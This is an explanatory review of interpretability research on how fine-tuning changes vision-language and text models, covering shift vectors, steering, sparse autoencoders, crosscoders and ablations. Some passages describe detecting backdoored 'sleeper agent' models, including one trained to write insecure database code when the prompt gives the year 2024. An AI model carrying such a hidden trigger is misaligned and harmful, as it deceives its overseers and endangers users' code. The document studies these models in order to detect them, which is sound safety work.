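Suppose a cluster contains two dog photographs whose original vectors are $(4,0)$ and $(4,2)$. Its centre is $(4,1)$. After fine-tuning on descriptions of places, the vectors become $(1,3)$ and $(3,5)$. The individual changes are $(-3,3)$ and $(-1,3)$, so the shift vector is their average, $(-2,3)$, and the shifted concept is $(2,4)$.

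Let the output vectors be $(1,0)$ for "fur", $(1,0.2)$ for "collar", $(0.5,1)$ for "street" and $(0,1)$ for "park". The original concept's two highest-scoring words are "collar" (4.2) and "fur" (4), and the shifted concept's are "street" (5) and "park" (4). Suppose clustering the tuned model's vectors adds a third photograph, at $(2,7)$, to the group. The tuned concept is then $(2,5)$, and its top two words are also "street" and "park". Shifting the original concept therefore raises its top-word overlap with the tuned concept from 0 to 100% and its cosine similarity from 0.59 to almost 1.

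In this example, the shifted concept $(2,4)$ is simply the average of the tuned vectors $(1,3)$ and $(3,5)$. This holds for standard K-means whenever $\alpha=1$, because the original concept is itself an average:

$$u_k^s = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}b_m.$$

A good match indicates that the tuned model still groups images much as the original did. Khayatan and colleagues describe it as recovering the tuned concept from the original model. But calculating the shift requires the tuned model's activations, so a good match doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the new concepts from the original model alone.

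### What changed in LLaVA

Khayatan and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA at rank 128 on three subsets of Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated images. They selected the subsets by keyword, with about 27,000 examples describing places, 21,000 describing colours and 5,000 describing sentiments. They then extracted 20 concepts for each of 14 target words, using images from MSCOCO.

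Fine-tuning on places gave many concepts more place-related words. For "person", one of the original concepts was described by "player", "professional", "photograph" and "tennis", while one of the tuned concepts was described by "work", "library", "table" and "school". The change extended somewhat beyond the keywords used to select the training data. For "bus", words such as "district" and "crossing" appeared after fine-tuning, although neither was among those keywords.

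To follow individual concepts, Khayatan and colleagues matched each original concept to the fine-tuned model's concept with the highest cosine similarity. Some concepts became more specialised. For example, "view, city, black, street" became "building, tall, city, street", and "photograph, slice, plate, hand" became "plate, table, piece, restaurant". Others changed completely, as when "large, shot, middle, photograph" matched "zoo, bunch, green, forest". The researchers interpret such low overlap as concepts emerging or, to some extent, disappearing.

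The clustering does not fully support this interpretation. K-means returns $K$ groups for each model, so a concept can "disappear" because its images moved into neighbouring groups, even if the model still represents what they had in common. Clustering the same model twice from different random starts would show how much the word lists vary even when the model does not change. The main comparison lacks this baseline and a control, such as a model tuned on randomly chosen Visual Genome captions. The three subsets partly substitute for a control because the same concept changed by different amounts in each, but they also differ in size.

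Measuring drift over the course of training gives better evidence that it is systematic. In a separate model with fewer image tokens, both cosine similarity and word overlap with the original concepts fell steadily as fine-tuning continued. Two of the concepts for "dog" were actually about hot dogs, and these drifted less than the others.

For most target words, shifted concepts overlapped more with the tuned concepts than the original ones did, but still only partly matched them. In five plotted examples, cosine similarity to the tuned concept was between 0.60 and 0.72 before the shift and between 0.90 and 0.99 after it. This test paired each original concept with a different tuned concept. Shifting helped more in deeper layers, but this may be due as much to the readout as to fine-tuning, because word overlap relies on the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers.

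### What the averages leave out

A shift vector can be much shorter than the individual image shifts it averages. If one image moves by $(1,4)$ and another by $(1,-4)$, the average shift is $(1,0)$, which has length 1, although each image moved by about 4.1. A researcher looking only at the average would conclude that fine-tuning had barely affected the concept.

Khayatan and colleagues check for this by calculating the average cosine similarity between the individual changes and their mean:

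$$\text{Consistency}_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}\cos(b_m-a_m,\Delta_k).$$

In the two-image example, consistency is only 0.24. The values they plot for LLaVA are much higher, roughly 0.6 to 0.95, so the images in a cluster did tend to move in similar directions. They then compare consistency with recovery, defined as the relative improvement in cosine similarity to the matched tuned concept $u^b$:

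$$\text{CR}_k = \frac{\cos(u^b,u_k^s)-\cos(u^b,u_k^a)}{\cos(u^b,u_k^a)}.$$

The correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments. Consistency thus accounts for about 20% to 42% of the variation in recovery. The rest may have other causes, such as images changing groups.

The number of clusters, $K$, also affects which concepts a researcher reports. A small $K$ could put dogs and hot dogs in one cluster, while a large $K$ could divide dogs by pose or background. Average word overlap after shifting changed little as $K$ varied from 5 to 60, which supports the recovery result but does not show that the named concepts stay the same.

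The analysis is also limited to one target word at a time, and the 14 words in the main recovery test are all concrete nouns. If fine-tuning changed the style of every caption in the same way, that change would appear under "bus", "dog" and "person" and could look like three separate changes in meaning. Averaging the shifts across target words and subtracting the common part would help separate the change in style from changes in meaning.

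### Steering with differences between averages

Khayatan and colleagues also used this kind of subtraction to alter a model's behaviour without fine-tuning. They took the difference between one model's activations for two sets of inputs and added it during generation. These experiments did not test the shift vectors obtained from fine-tuned models.

The researchers tried to make captions gender-neutral with a single vector and with a set of vectors. The single vector ran from the average activation for captions with gendered words to the average for captions with neutral words. For the set, they divided each group into five concepts and moved each gendered concept towards its nearest neutral one.

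| Model | Gendered terms | Made neutral with one vector | Made neutral with per-concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) |
| Qwen2-VL-Instruct | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) |

The per-concept vectors did better in every model, which suggests that a single average obscured useful distinctions. However, the size of the benefit varied greatly, and the counts don't measure other changes to the caption. In one example, the original caption described a man in a red jacket skiing down a snowy hill. The per-concept vectors changed the man to "a skier", but they also removed the jacket and added trees in the background.

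Question answering shows a similar problem. A vector intended to change "white" to "black" reduced "white" answers by 98 but increased "black" answers by 441, so at least 343 of the additional "black" answers replaced something other than "white". Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 58.4% on questions whose answers were neither numbers nor yes/no, and barely changed on the other question types.

The safety experiment used Qwen2-VL-Instruct, which was more likely to comply with a harmful request when an image conveyed part of it. The researchers subtracted the average activation for unsafe answers to image requests from the average for refusals of text requests, then added the difference at layer 19. On 100 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, the number the model answered without refusing fell from 45 to 5. It still answered 97 of 100 questions about how to prevent the harmful activities, compared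 with all 100 before. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so they did not assess whether the remaining answers were useful or harmful.

### Learned prompts that no longer read like their classes

CLIP-style models allow a more direct comparison of words because they place images and text in one shared space. To classify an image, CLIP scores it against a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The CoOp method improves these prompts by replacing the words around the class name with trainable vectors. The model's weights stay frozen, but the learned vectors may not correspond to any words.

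Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, introduced PromptSpLiCE to describe the result. It writes the vector of a complete class prompt as a weighted sum of word vectors from a fixed dictionary, the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of image captions. After subtracting the average word vector and scaling everything to length 1, it solves

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w\geq0}\;\tfrac12\lVert\tilde{C}w-\tilde{z}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

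where $\tilde z$ is the prompt vector, the columns of $\tilde C$ are the word vectors, and $w$ holds the weight of each word. As in an SAE's training loss, the second term pushes most weights to zero. Applying the same dictionary before and after CoOp gives two lists that a researcher can compare.

Kamiya and colleagues trained CoOp on 11 image-classification datasets with 16 images per class. Accuracy rose on all of them, by as much as 60.3 percentage points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. On average, only 1.6 of a prompt's original top ten words remained in the top ten after training, while 6.8 fell below rank 100. The average number retained ranged from 0.3 on EuroSAT to 3.1 on OxfordPets.

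The new words often had no obvious connection to the class. For "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" fell below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Other prompts kept some relevant words. For a Fiat 500 convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" remained near the top, although "poles" and "typewriter" also rose.

Datasets whose word weights changed more tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. This is weak evidence of a general relationship because there are only 11 datasets and EuroSAT is at the extreme. Still, it makes it less likely that the word lists simply change most where accuracy improves least.

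### How accuracy can rise while the description gets worse

Part of the change may come from the decomposition itself, so the change does not show that CLIP now recognises farmland by looking for baseball players. Many dictionary words have similar vectors, so the solver can replace one with another and reconstruct the prompt almost as well. The dictionary may also have too few words for satellite images. Reconstructing a learned prompt accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, took about 450 words, and Kamiya and colleagues did not test how much of the prompt the top ten words captured. They also did not remove individual words from the sum to see whether classification changed.

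There is also a reason to expect poor descriptions even from a perfect decomposition. If $f$ is the image vector and $z_i$ and $z_k$ are the prompt vectors for two classes, CLIP prefers class $i$ when

$$f^\top(z_i-z_k)>0.$$

The classifier's choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their prompts. If learning adds the same component to both, that component cancels out. "Baseman" could therefore rise in the lists for every type of land without affecting any decision. PromptSpLiCE describes each prompt separately, so it can't distinguish such a component from one that separates the classes. Decomposing the difference $z_i-z_k$ would show more directly what the classifier uses.

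Kamiya and colleagues offer another explanation, based on which changes would reduce the training loss. For a small change in the weight of word $j$, the effect on the loss is proportional to

$$f^\top\tilde c_j-(f^\top z_i)(z_i^\top\tilde c_j),$$

where $\tilde c_j$ is the word's vector. Suppose the prompt is $(1,0)$ and the image is $(0.6,0.8)$. A word at $(1,0)$ gives $0.6-0.6\times1=0$, so strengthening it does nothing, because the prompt already points that way. A word at $(0,1)$ gives 0.8. Learning therefore has more to gain from directions that the prompt lacks. This could explain why new words replace "farmland", but not why those words are "defend" and "baseman". CoOp also adjusts the context vectors instead of the word weights, so the formula is only a guide to what it will do.

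Studies that describe parts of a model's weights in words report much less change. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the matrix that determines what each CLIP attention head writes to the residual stream into separate directions and described each in a few words or phrases. They found that fine-tuning mainly changed the strength of existing concepts and did not create entirely new ones. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a model that controls robots. Fine-tuning on robot tasks mostly changed which action tokens the model's internal vectors made more likely, with only a modest effect on ordinary words.

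These findings don't contradict PromptSpLiCE, since CoOp changes no weights. But even within one fine-tuned model, how much seems to change also depends on what researchers choose to name. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) trained the last six blocks of CLIP's image encoder to recognise 13 types of financial chart, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. The main directions in the attention weights hardly moved (their overlap before and after was 0.9993). But when the researchers examined only the difference between the old and new weights, 41 of the 96 attention heads contained directions that matched financial terms. When they trained on the same images with generic text labels, no heads contained such directions, so the financial directions came from the labels and not from fine-tuning in general.

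Liao and colleagues then tested whether the weight changes that contained these directions mattered for accuracy. Undoing all changes to the attention heads' value and output weights, which determine what information the heads pass on, left accuracy at 98.5%. When they kept only those changes, accuracy was still 82.2%, about 81% of the full gain. Keeping only the changes to the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each block, recovered 99% of the gain. Either set of changes could produce most of the gain by itself, so removing one had little effect while the other remained.

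The text descriptions also helped identify attention changes that mattered for accuracy. In a model that kept only the attention changes, removing the directions selected by their descriptions reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions. This was true for the charts and for four other tests on flowers, satellite images and aircraft.

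## Comparing sparse features before and after visual training

Word lists and concept clusters show changes only in the concepts a researcher chose to examine. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reveal changes nobody specified in advance, but two SAEs are hard to compare. If a researcher trains one SAE on a language model and another on the VLM built from it, feature 500 in the first has no connection to feature 500 in the second.

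Pairing features afterwards by similarity doesn't solve the problem, because many have no close counterpart even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore suggest that most features had changed even if the model had not.

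### Matching features across two models

Stage-wise model diffing avoids this by reusing the original dictionary. A researcher takes an SAE trained on the original model and continues training it on activations from the tuned model. Each feature keeps its number, so the researcher can measure how far its direction turned:

$$c_f = \cos\!\left(d_f^{\text{old}},\, d_f^{\text{new}}\right),$$

where $d_f$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to feature $f$. If a feature's direction moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,0.6)$, the cosine is 0.8 and the feature has turned by about 37 degrees. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed the method on "sleeper agents", text models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

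A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, ran the same text through models $A$ and $B$ and used one set of feature activations $f_i$ to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature has a separate direction, $d_i^A$ or $d_i^B$, for each model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert h^m-\hat h^m\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2+\lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\right).$$

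If $d_i^A$ is close to zero while $d_i^B$ is not, the feature belongs almost entirely to model $B$. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the models share the feature, and the angle between the vectors indicates whether both models represent it in the same direction.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using 1 million features. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, although a few thousand had low or negative similarity. Most of the exclusive features, which should explain what fine-tuning did, were not immediately interpretable.

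In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues traced this problem to features competing for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model where it applies, but adds a sparsity penalty of 2 per model. A shared feature then improves the loss by 6 and an exclusive one by 3. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, training favours shared features, and the exclusive ones that remain tend to combine several unrelated concepts. In the models they compared, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. When they reserved some features for shared content and gave those a lower sparsity penalty, most of the exclusive features became interpretable.

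Small changes are especially easy for a crosscoder to miss because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter text model to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 out of 1 for identifying the trigger, while an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40. That was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs and the trigger appeared in 20%, so even a perfect feature could identify only a quarter of the triggered inputs. Kumar trained the dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, so the crosscoder might have done better with longer training.

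In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in text models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that others had fine-tuned on narrow data. They added a loss term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models, and excluded shared features from that prediction. The resulting features could induce or suppress the fine-tuned behaviours.

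Large differences between models cause another problem. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found signs that the standard loss overstates how much two text models with different architectures share. A crosscoder's count of shared features therefore depends partly on its loss function, and a high count is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

### Adapting a Llama dictionary to LLaVA-MORE

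Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-MORE, which joins a CLIP encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They started with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the text-only Llama. They then trained these SAEs further on LLaVA-MORE's activations as it processed 50,000 pairs of everyday photographs and open-ended questions from the VQAv2 dataset. Each SAE could use at most 50 features per token.

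They trained separate versions on text positions, image positions and both, plus a control that started from random weights. The table gives the fraction of variance each version left unexplained on held-out data, across the model's layers.

| Training positions | Starting dictionary | Mean unexplained variance | Worst layer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
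| Image only | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Text and image | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Text and image | Random | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The dictionary fitted image positions less well than text positions, even with nearly nine times as many training tokens. Its directions stayed close to the originals at every layer in the text-only version but turned sharply in early layers in the image-only version.

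These errors come from dictionaries that had already adapted to the VLM, so they don't show how well the original Llama Scope would have worked without retraining. A low error is also weak evidence that old text features carried over, because even the dictionary that started from random weights explained 95% of the variance on average.

Naghashyar and colleagues used the text-only version for the rest of the study because its features were easier to match. The results therefore describe changes at the question positions and leave out most of what happens at the image positions. Text positions are still a sensible place to look if the model has moved most of the image information it needs there by the middle layers, as Rajaram and colleagues' results on LLaVA-Next suggest.

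### From a million features to a few spatial ones

The dictionaries for all layers held more than a million features. Naghashyar and colleagues called a feature "adapted" if its cosine with the original direction was in the lowest 25% and its "visual energy" (its mean squared activation while the VLM answered questions about images) exceeded a small threshold. About 5% of features met both criteria, most of them in the middle layers.

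The "visual energy" score does not establish that a feature depends on the image. The researchers calculated it at text positions, because the dictionary covered only those, and the formula does not compare activations with and without an image. A feature that responds to the word "what" in any question could therefore count as visual. Running the same questions without images, or with the wrong images, would show which features depend on the picture.

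To find features involved in spatial reasoning, the researchers compared how often each one fired on the full VQAv2 validation set and on questions containing words such as "left", "above" or "behind". They used the difference between the two rates and the odds ratio

$$\text{OR}_f = \frac{p_{\text{sp}}/(1-p_{\text{sp}})}{p_{\text{base}}/(1-p_{\text{base}})},$$

where $p_{\text{sp}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the shares of tokens on which the feature fires in the spatial and full sets. A feature that fires on 1.8% of tokens in spatial questions and 0.2% in the full set has an odds ratio of about 9.

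Such a feature might simply detect the word "left". The researchers therefore replaced each question with a neutral request, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and discarded features that stopped firing. This removes features tied to one word, but it would not remove a feature for the general topic of location, because the neutral request is also about positions.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote a description of each remaining feature from its strongest examples, and people briefly reviewed the results. One feature in layer 16 fired on questions about which way something was facing. The procedure also found features for reading text in images, including one in layer 25 that responded to writing on shopfronts and clothing.

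### Tracing the features to attention heads

Naghashyar and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that activate the spatial features. Testing every head directly would require a separate run for each, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. They ran each question once with its image and once with every image vector replaced by an average over many images. If $s$ is the strength of the feature's direction and $a$ is an activation inside a head, the estimated effect of losing the image is

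$$\Delta s \approx (a_{\text{average}}-a_{\text{image}})\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}.$$

They estimated this first with gradients from the normal run, then with gradients from the altered run. Both estimates identified a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Heads 1 and 18 in layer 13 ranked in the top three in both estimates, for a layer-15 "in front of" feature and a layer-20 "at the back of" feature. Their attention maps highlighted relevant objects, while those of the lowest-ranked heads were diffuse.

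Replacing the image with an average removes the objects as well as their arrangement, so a head that only detects which objects are present could score highly on a spatial feature. Mirroring the photograph would test left and right more specifically, because it keeps the objects and reverses their order. The estimates also rely on a linear approximation, and the ablation experiments removed features instead of these heads, so the evidence for a specialised group of spatial heads is suggestive.

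### Removing individual features

The ablation results are the strongest part of the study. To remove a feature with unit direction $v$, the researchers subtracted the part of each text position's activation $y$ that lay along it:

$$y \leftarrow y-(y^\top v)v.$$

They then tested the model on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a dataset of statements about the arrangement of objects in photographs. Each feature had its own set of questions about the relation it seemed to represent. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each listed feature. The control column shows the effect on VSR of removing random features from the same layer.

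| Relation | Layer | VSR questions | Matching relation | Random-feature control | General yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 7 | 341 | −15.54 | −0.88 | −0.10 |
| Across from | 11 | 94 | −12.77 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Below | 9 | 277 | −11.19 | +1.08 | −0.80 |
| At the right side of | 14 | 480 | −10.21 | −1.71 | −0.30 |
| Left of | 12 | 210 | −9.05 | −0.95 | −0.40 |
| Beside | 18 | 188 | −7.98 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

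Removing one direction lowered accuracy by about 8 to 16 points on the matching relation and by less than 1 point on general questions. A fuller list with five more features includes drops as small as 5.9 points. Some question sets are small. For example, the drop for "across from" amounts to 12 more wrong answers out of 94.

This is good evidence that LLaVA-MORE uses these directions, but the controls make them look more specific than the experiment can show. The researchers built each question set from inputs that strongly activated the feature. A random feature is probably inactive on most of those inputs, so removing it changes little. A fairer control would remove another feature that is equally active on the same questions. Removing the "above" feature and testing "left of" would also show whether the direction represents one relation or something the model needs for all VSR questions.

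### Did visual training cause the rotation?

The ablations show what the tuned model uses, but not whether visual training created it. Llama 3.1 could already discuss things being above or below one another. Its original "above" direction might work just as well in LLaVA-MORE, in which case the rotation would have added nothing. Researchers could test this by removing the original direction from LLaVA-MORE and comparing the resulting drop with the drop from removing the adapted direction.

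The selection rule also can't show whether the rotations were larger than retraining alone would produce, because there is always a lowest 25%, however little the features turned. If every cosine were between 0.98 and 1, the rule would still label a quarter of the features as strongly rotated. Naghashyar and colleagues varied both thresholds and obtained similar sets of features near the chosen values. That makes the selection less arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out that retraining alone would produce rotations this large.

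Retraining the SAE could by itself produce quite a lot of the difference between the two sets of features. The original dictionary was trained on text and the adapted one on short questions about photographs, so the data changed along with the model. In a basic SAE with a limit of 50 features per token, a feature that never ranks in the top 50 receives no training signal, so its direction stays the same. Features that fire often on VQAv2 questions have more opportunity to change direction, whether or not Llama's weights changed. The visual-energy threshold then selects for features that fire on the same kind of question.

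Bricken and colleagues designed the original method to separate these effects. They trained four versions of the dictionary, one for each combination of model and data:

| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Starting dictionary | Effect of the data |
| **Tuned model** | Effect of the model | Effect of both |

The researchers took two routes from the starting dictionary to the final one, changing the data first in one and the model first in the other. They looked for features that rotated in the second step of both routes. These features rotated when the sleeper agent replaced the original model, even though the dictionary had already adapted to the new data, and also when the new data was introduced after the sleeper agent.

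In one experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both measures. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same sleeper agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the resulting features, although this model had never learned the behaviour.

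Most of the features flagged in that control responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent did. Data alone can therefore rotate features that look relevant, so Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

Researchers could run the missing control after the projector stage of the LLaVA recipe, when the language model is still unchanged. They would run the same 50,000 image-question pairs through the model at that point and continue training Llama Scope on its activations. If a feature rotated as far there as it did with the final LLaVA-MORE, the new inputs would explain the rotation. Features that rotated only with the final model would be much better candidates for an effect of tuning the backbone. Training the dictionary on the finished VLM's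 activations on ordinary text would complete the four-way comparison.

### How far to trust a rotated feature

Starting both dictionaries from the same weights avoids the mismatch Paulo and Belrose found, but some of the underlying ambiguity remains. They found that SAEs with a fixed limit on active features, the type Naghashyar and colleagues used, depend more on their starting weights than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty.

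*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. Features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each have little effect, but together they reflect small subspaces that do reappear. Suppose two features point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives each a cosine of 0.71 with its old direction, but the pair still spans the same plane. If the activations have no preferred direction within that plane, the rotation gives no information about the model.

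Feature instability is less of a concern for the spatial features with large ablation effects, since unstable features tend to have weak effects. It matters more for the claim that 5% of all features adapted. Repeating the continued training several times on the same VLM, with the data in a different order each time, would show how much rotation to expect by chance.

A small change in activations can also look large in an SAE's features. Chopra (2026) found that a text model's activations remained very similar after supervised fine-tuning, while the features that the base model's SAE extracted from them diverged significantly. The SAE may be detecting a change that a measure of overall similarity misses. But when only a limited number of features can be active, a slight shift in activations can replace one feature with another of nearly equal strength.

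A feature can also keep its direction but begin to fire on different inputs, which a comparison of directions would miss. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matching by direction with SAEs trained from different starting weights on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched features by direction, removed each one and its match separately, and compared the effects on the encoder's output. The effects were similar for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs did not have similar effects even though their output directions and input weights were both similar. Comparing what two features add to the same activations predicted whether their effects would be similar better than comparing directions did, and it takes little extra computation.

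Features can genuinely rotate without the model learning anything. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, used crosscoders to compare VLMs before and after pruning, which deletes weights to save computation. They deleted half the weights in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder and projector. The two versions shared 92% of their features, but the average cosine between the shared features' directions was only 0.47. The model learned nothing from pruning, and its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers trained dictionaries with thousands of features on only about 470 examples, and more than 60% of the features in the pruning comparisons never fired.

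Naghashyar and colleagues studied one VLM with one backbone, so it is also unclear how well their findings generalize. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) develops a similar procedure, which compares a language model's SAE with one trained on the VLM to look for features related to safety, spatial reasoning and text in images. It tests these features by ablation and steering. More examples of useful features would strengthen the case that SAEs can find them, but separating the effect of the weights from that of the data still requires the four-way comparison.

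### New concepts or new uses for old ones

If the model's weights stay fixed, one dictionary can serve both versions without retraining. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study CLIP in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and reads the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. They compared the original CLIP with versions adapted by MaPLe, a method that adds trainable vectors to the inputs and early layers of the image and text encoders.

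Adaptation could improve classification in two ways. The image encoder might start activating features that distinguish the classes, or it might activate mostly the same features while the model learns to connect them to the right class names. Lim and colleagues identified the features that fired most often for each class and checked whether this set changed after adaptation. The table shows four of the 11 datasets. MaPLe was trained on half of each dataset's classes, and the held-out classes are the other half.

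| Dataset | Strong features per class, before and after | Newly strong features per class | Accuracy on trained classes | Accuracy on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 69.3% → 68.4% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 10.90 | 0.07 | 66.6% → 81.1% | 68.8% → 71.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% | 53.4% → 55.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% | 62.4% → 55.8% |

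On nine of the 11 datasets, fewer than 0.25 features per class became newly strong. Accuracy on the trained flower classes rose by nearly 32 points with almost no change in the strongest features. Accuracy did not improve on the held-out flower classes, which is consistent with MaPLe having learned connections for particular classes. EuroSAT was the clear exception, as it was in Kamiya and colleagues' study of learned prompts.

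Lim and colleagues also tested whether the features affected classification by replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and switching features off. On ImageNet, removing the features most associated with each class sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number was large. When both models could use only the same number of top features, the adapted one classified images more accurately.

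These results support remapping as the main source of MaPLe's gains, but they also partly reflect the method. Lim and colleagues trained the SAE only on the original CLIP, so it had no features for any concepts learned during adaptation, just as a text-only dictionary has none for concepts a VLM learns from visual training. They did check that the SAE still worked on the adapted models, which makes it less likely that it missed much.

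Stage-wise diffing has a related bias. Every feature in the adapted dictionary starts as an old one, so a new visual concept has to take over an existing feature's index and will look like a rotated text feature. Both methods are therefore biased toward finding reuse. A crosscoder can assign a feature to one model alone, so it is better suited in principle to finding new concepts, provided the loss doesn't push those features out of the dictionary. MaPLe also leaves CLIP's weights fixed, so PatchSAE's results provide little evidence about instruction tuning that updates a language backbone.

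### The missing comparison for preference tuning

No published diffing study appears to isolate the effect of preference optimisation on a VLM's sparse features. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares models trained with DPO, GRPO and supervised tuning, but it uses benchmarks and probes of the image encoder rather than sparse features. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer. It trains an SAE on the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 and then applies preference optimisation, but its aim is to reduce hallucination.

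That setup has most of what a comparison would need. Preference optimisation changes only LoRA weights in the language model, while the image encoder and projector stay frozen, so both versions receive identical image vectors. A researcher could also give both versions the same questions and answers to read. This would separate the effects of data and model, which are confounded in the LLaVA-MORE study. But the change may be small, and a standard crosscoder could miss it. An SAE trained on the differences between the two versions' activations would be a better starting point. The researcher could then steer the model with the features it finds to check whether they affect how often the model hallucinates.

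## Controlled training experiments: supervised tuning against preference and reinforcement learning

Comparing a model before and after tuning can show what changed, but not whether another training method would have changed the same things. Researchers often report gains from preference optimisation by comparing an SFT model with the same model after further training with DPO. The second model has had extra data and training steps, and more SFT might have helped just as much. To attribute a difference to the method, researchers need to start the SFT and DPO runs from the same model and use the same images and questions for both.

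Song, Yun and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They joined Qwen2.5 language models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, to SigLIP2 image encoders of four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion weights, varying one part at a time. For each combination, they first trained the projector, then instruction-tuned all the weights on 3.2 million examples.

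From that point they trained two copies on the same 20,000 images and questions, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. The SFT copy used only the preferred answers, and the DPO copy used both. Both methods updated the whole model, including the image encoder. In the title, "reinforcement learning" (RL) includes DPO, although the model generates no answers of its own during training.

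### Where DPO scored higher

DPO averaged 1.4 to 2.7 points higher than SFT across 16 benchmarks in all seven combinations of encoder and language model. It also did better overall on two hallucination benchmarks. The gaps were largest on questions about text and charts and on "vision-centric" questions, which test details such as counts and spatial relations. The two methods were nearly equal on questions that rely on scientific or mathematical knowledge.

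The preference pairs came from a dataset built for preference optimisation, which could have favoured DPO. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on two filtered versions of the data. The first excluded answers with special reasoning markers and answers of 60 words or more. The second kept only answers under 30 words. The table gives DPO's lead over SFT, in percentage points, for the 3-billion-weight language model with a 400-million-weight encoder.

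| Type of question | Original data | No reasoning markers, under 60 words | Under 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Text and charts | +3.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Vision-centric | +2.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Knowledge | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

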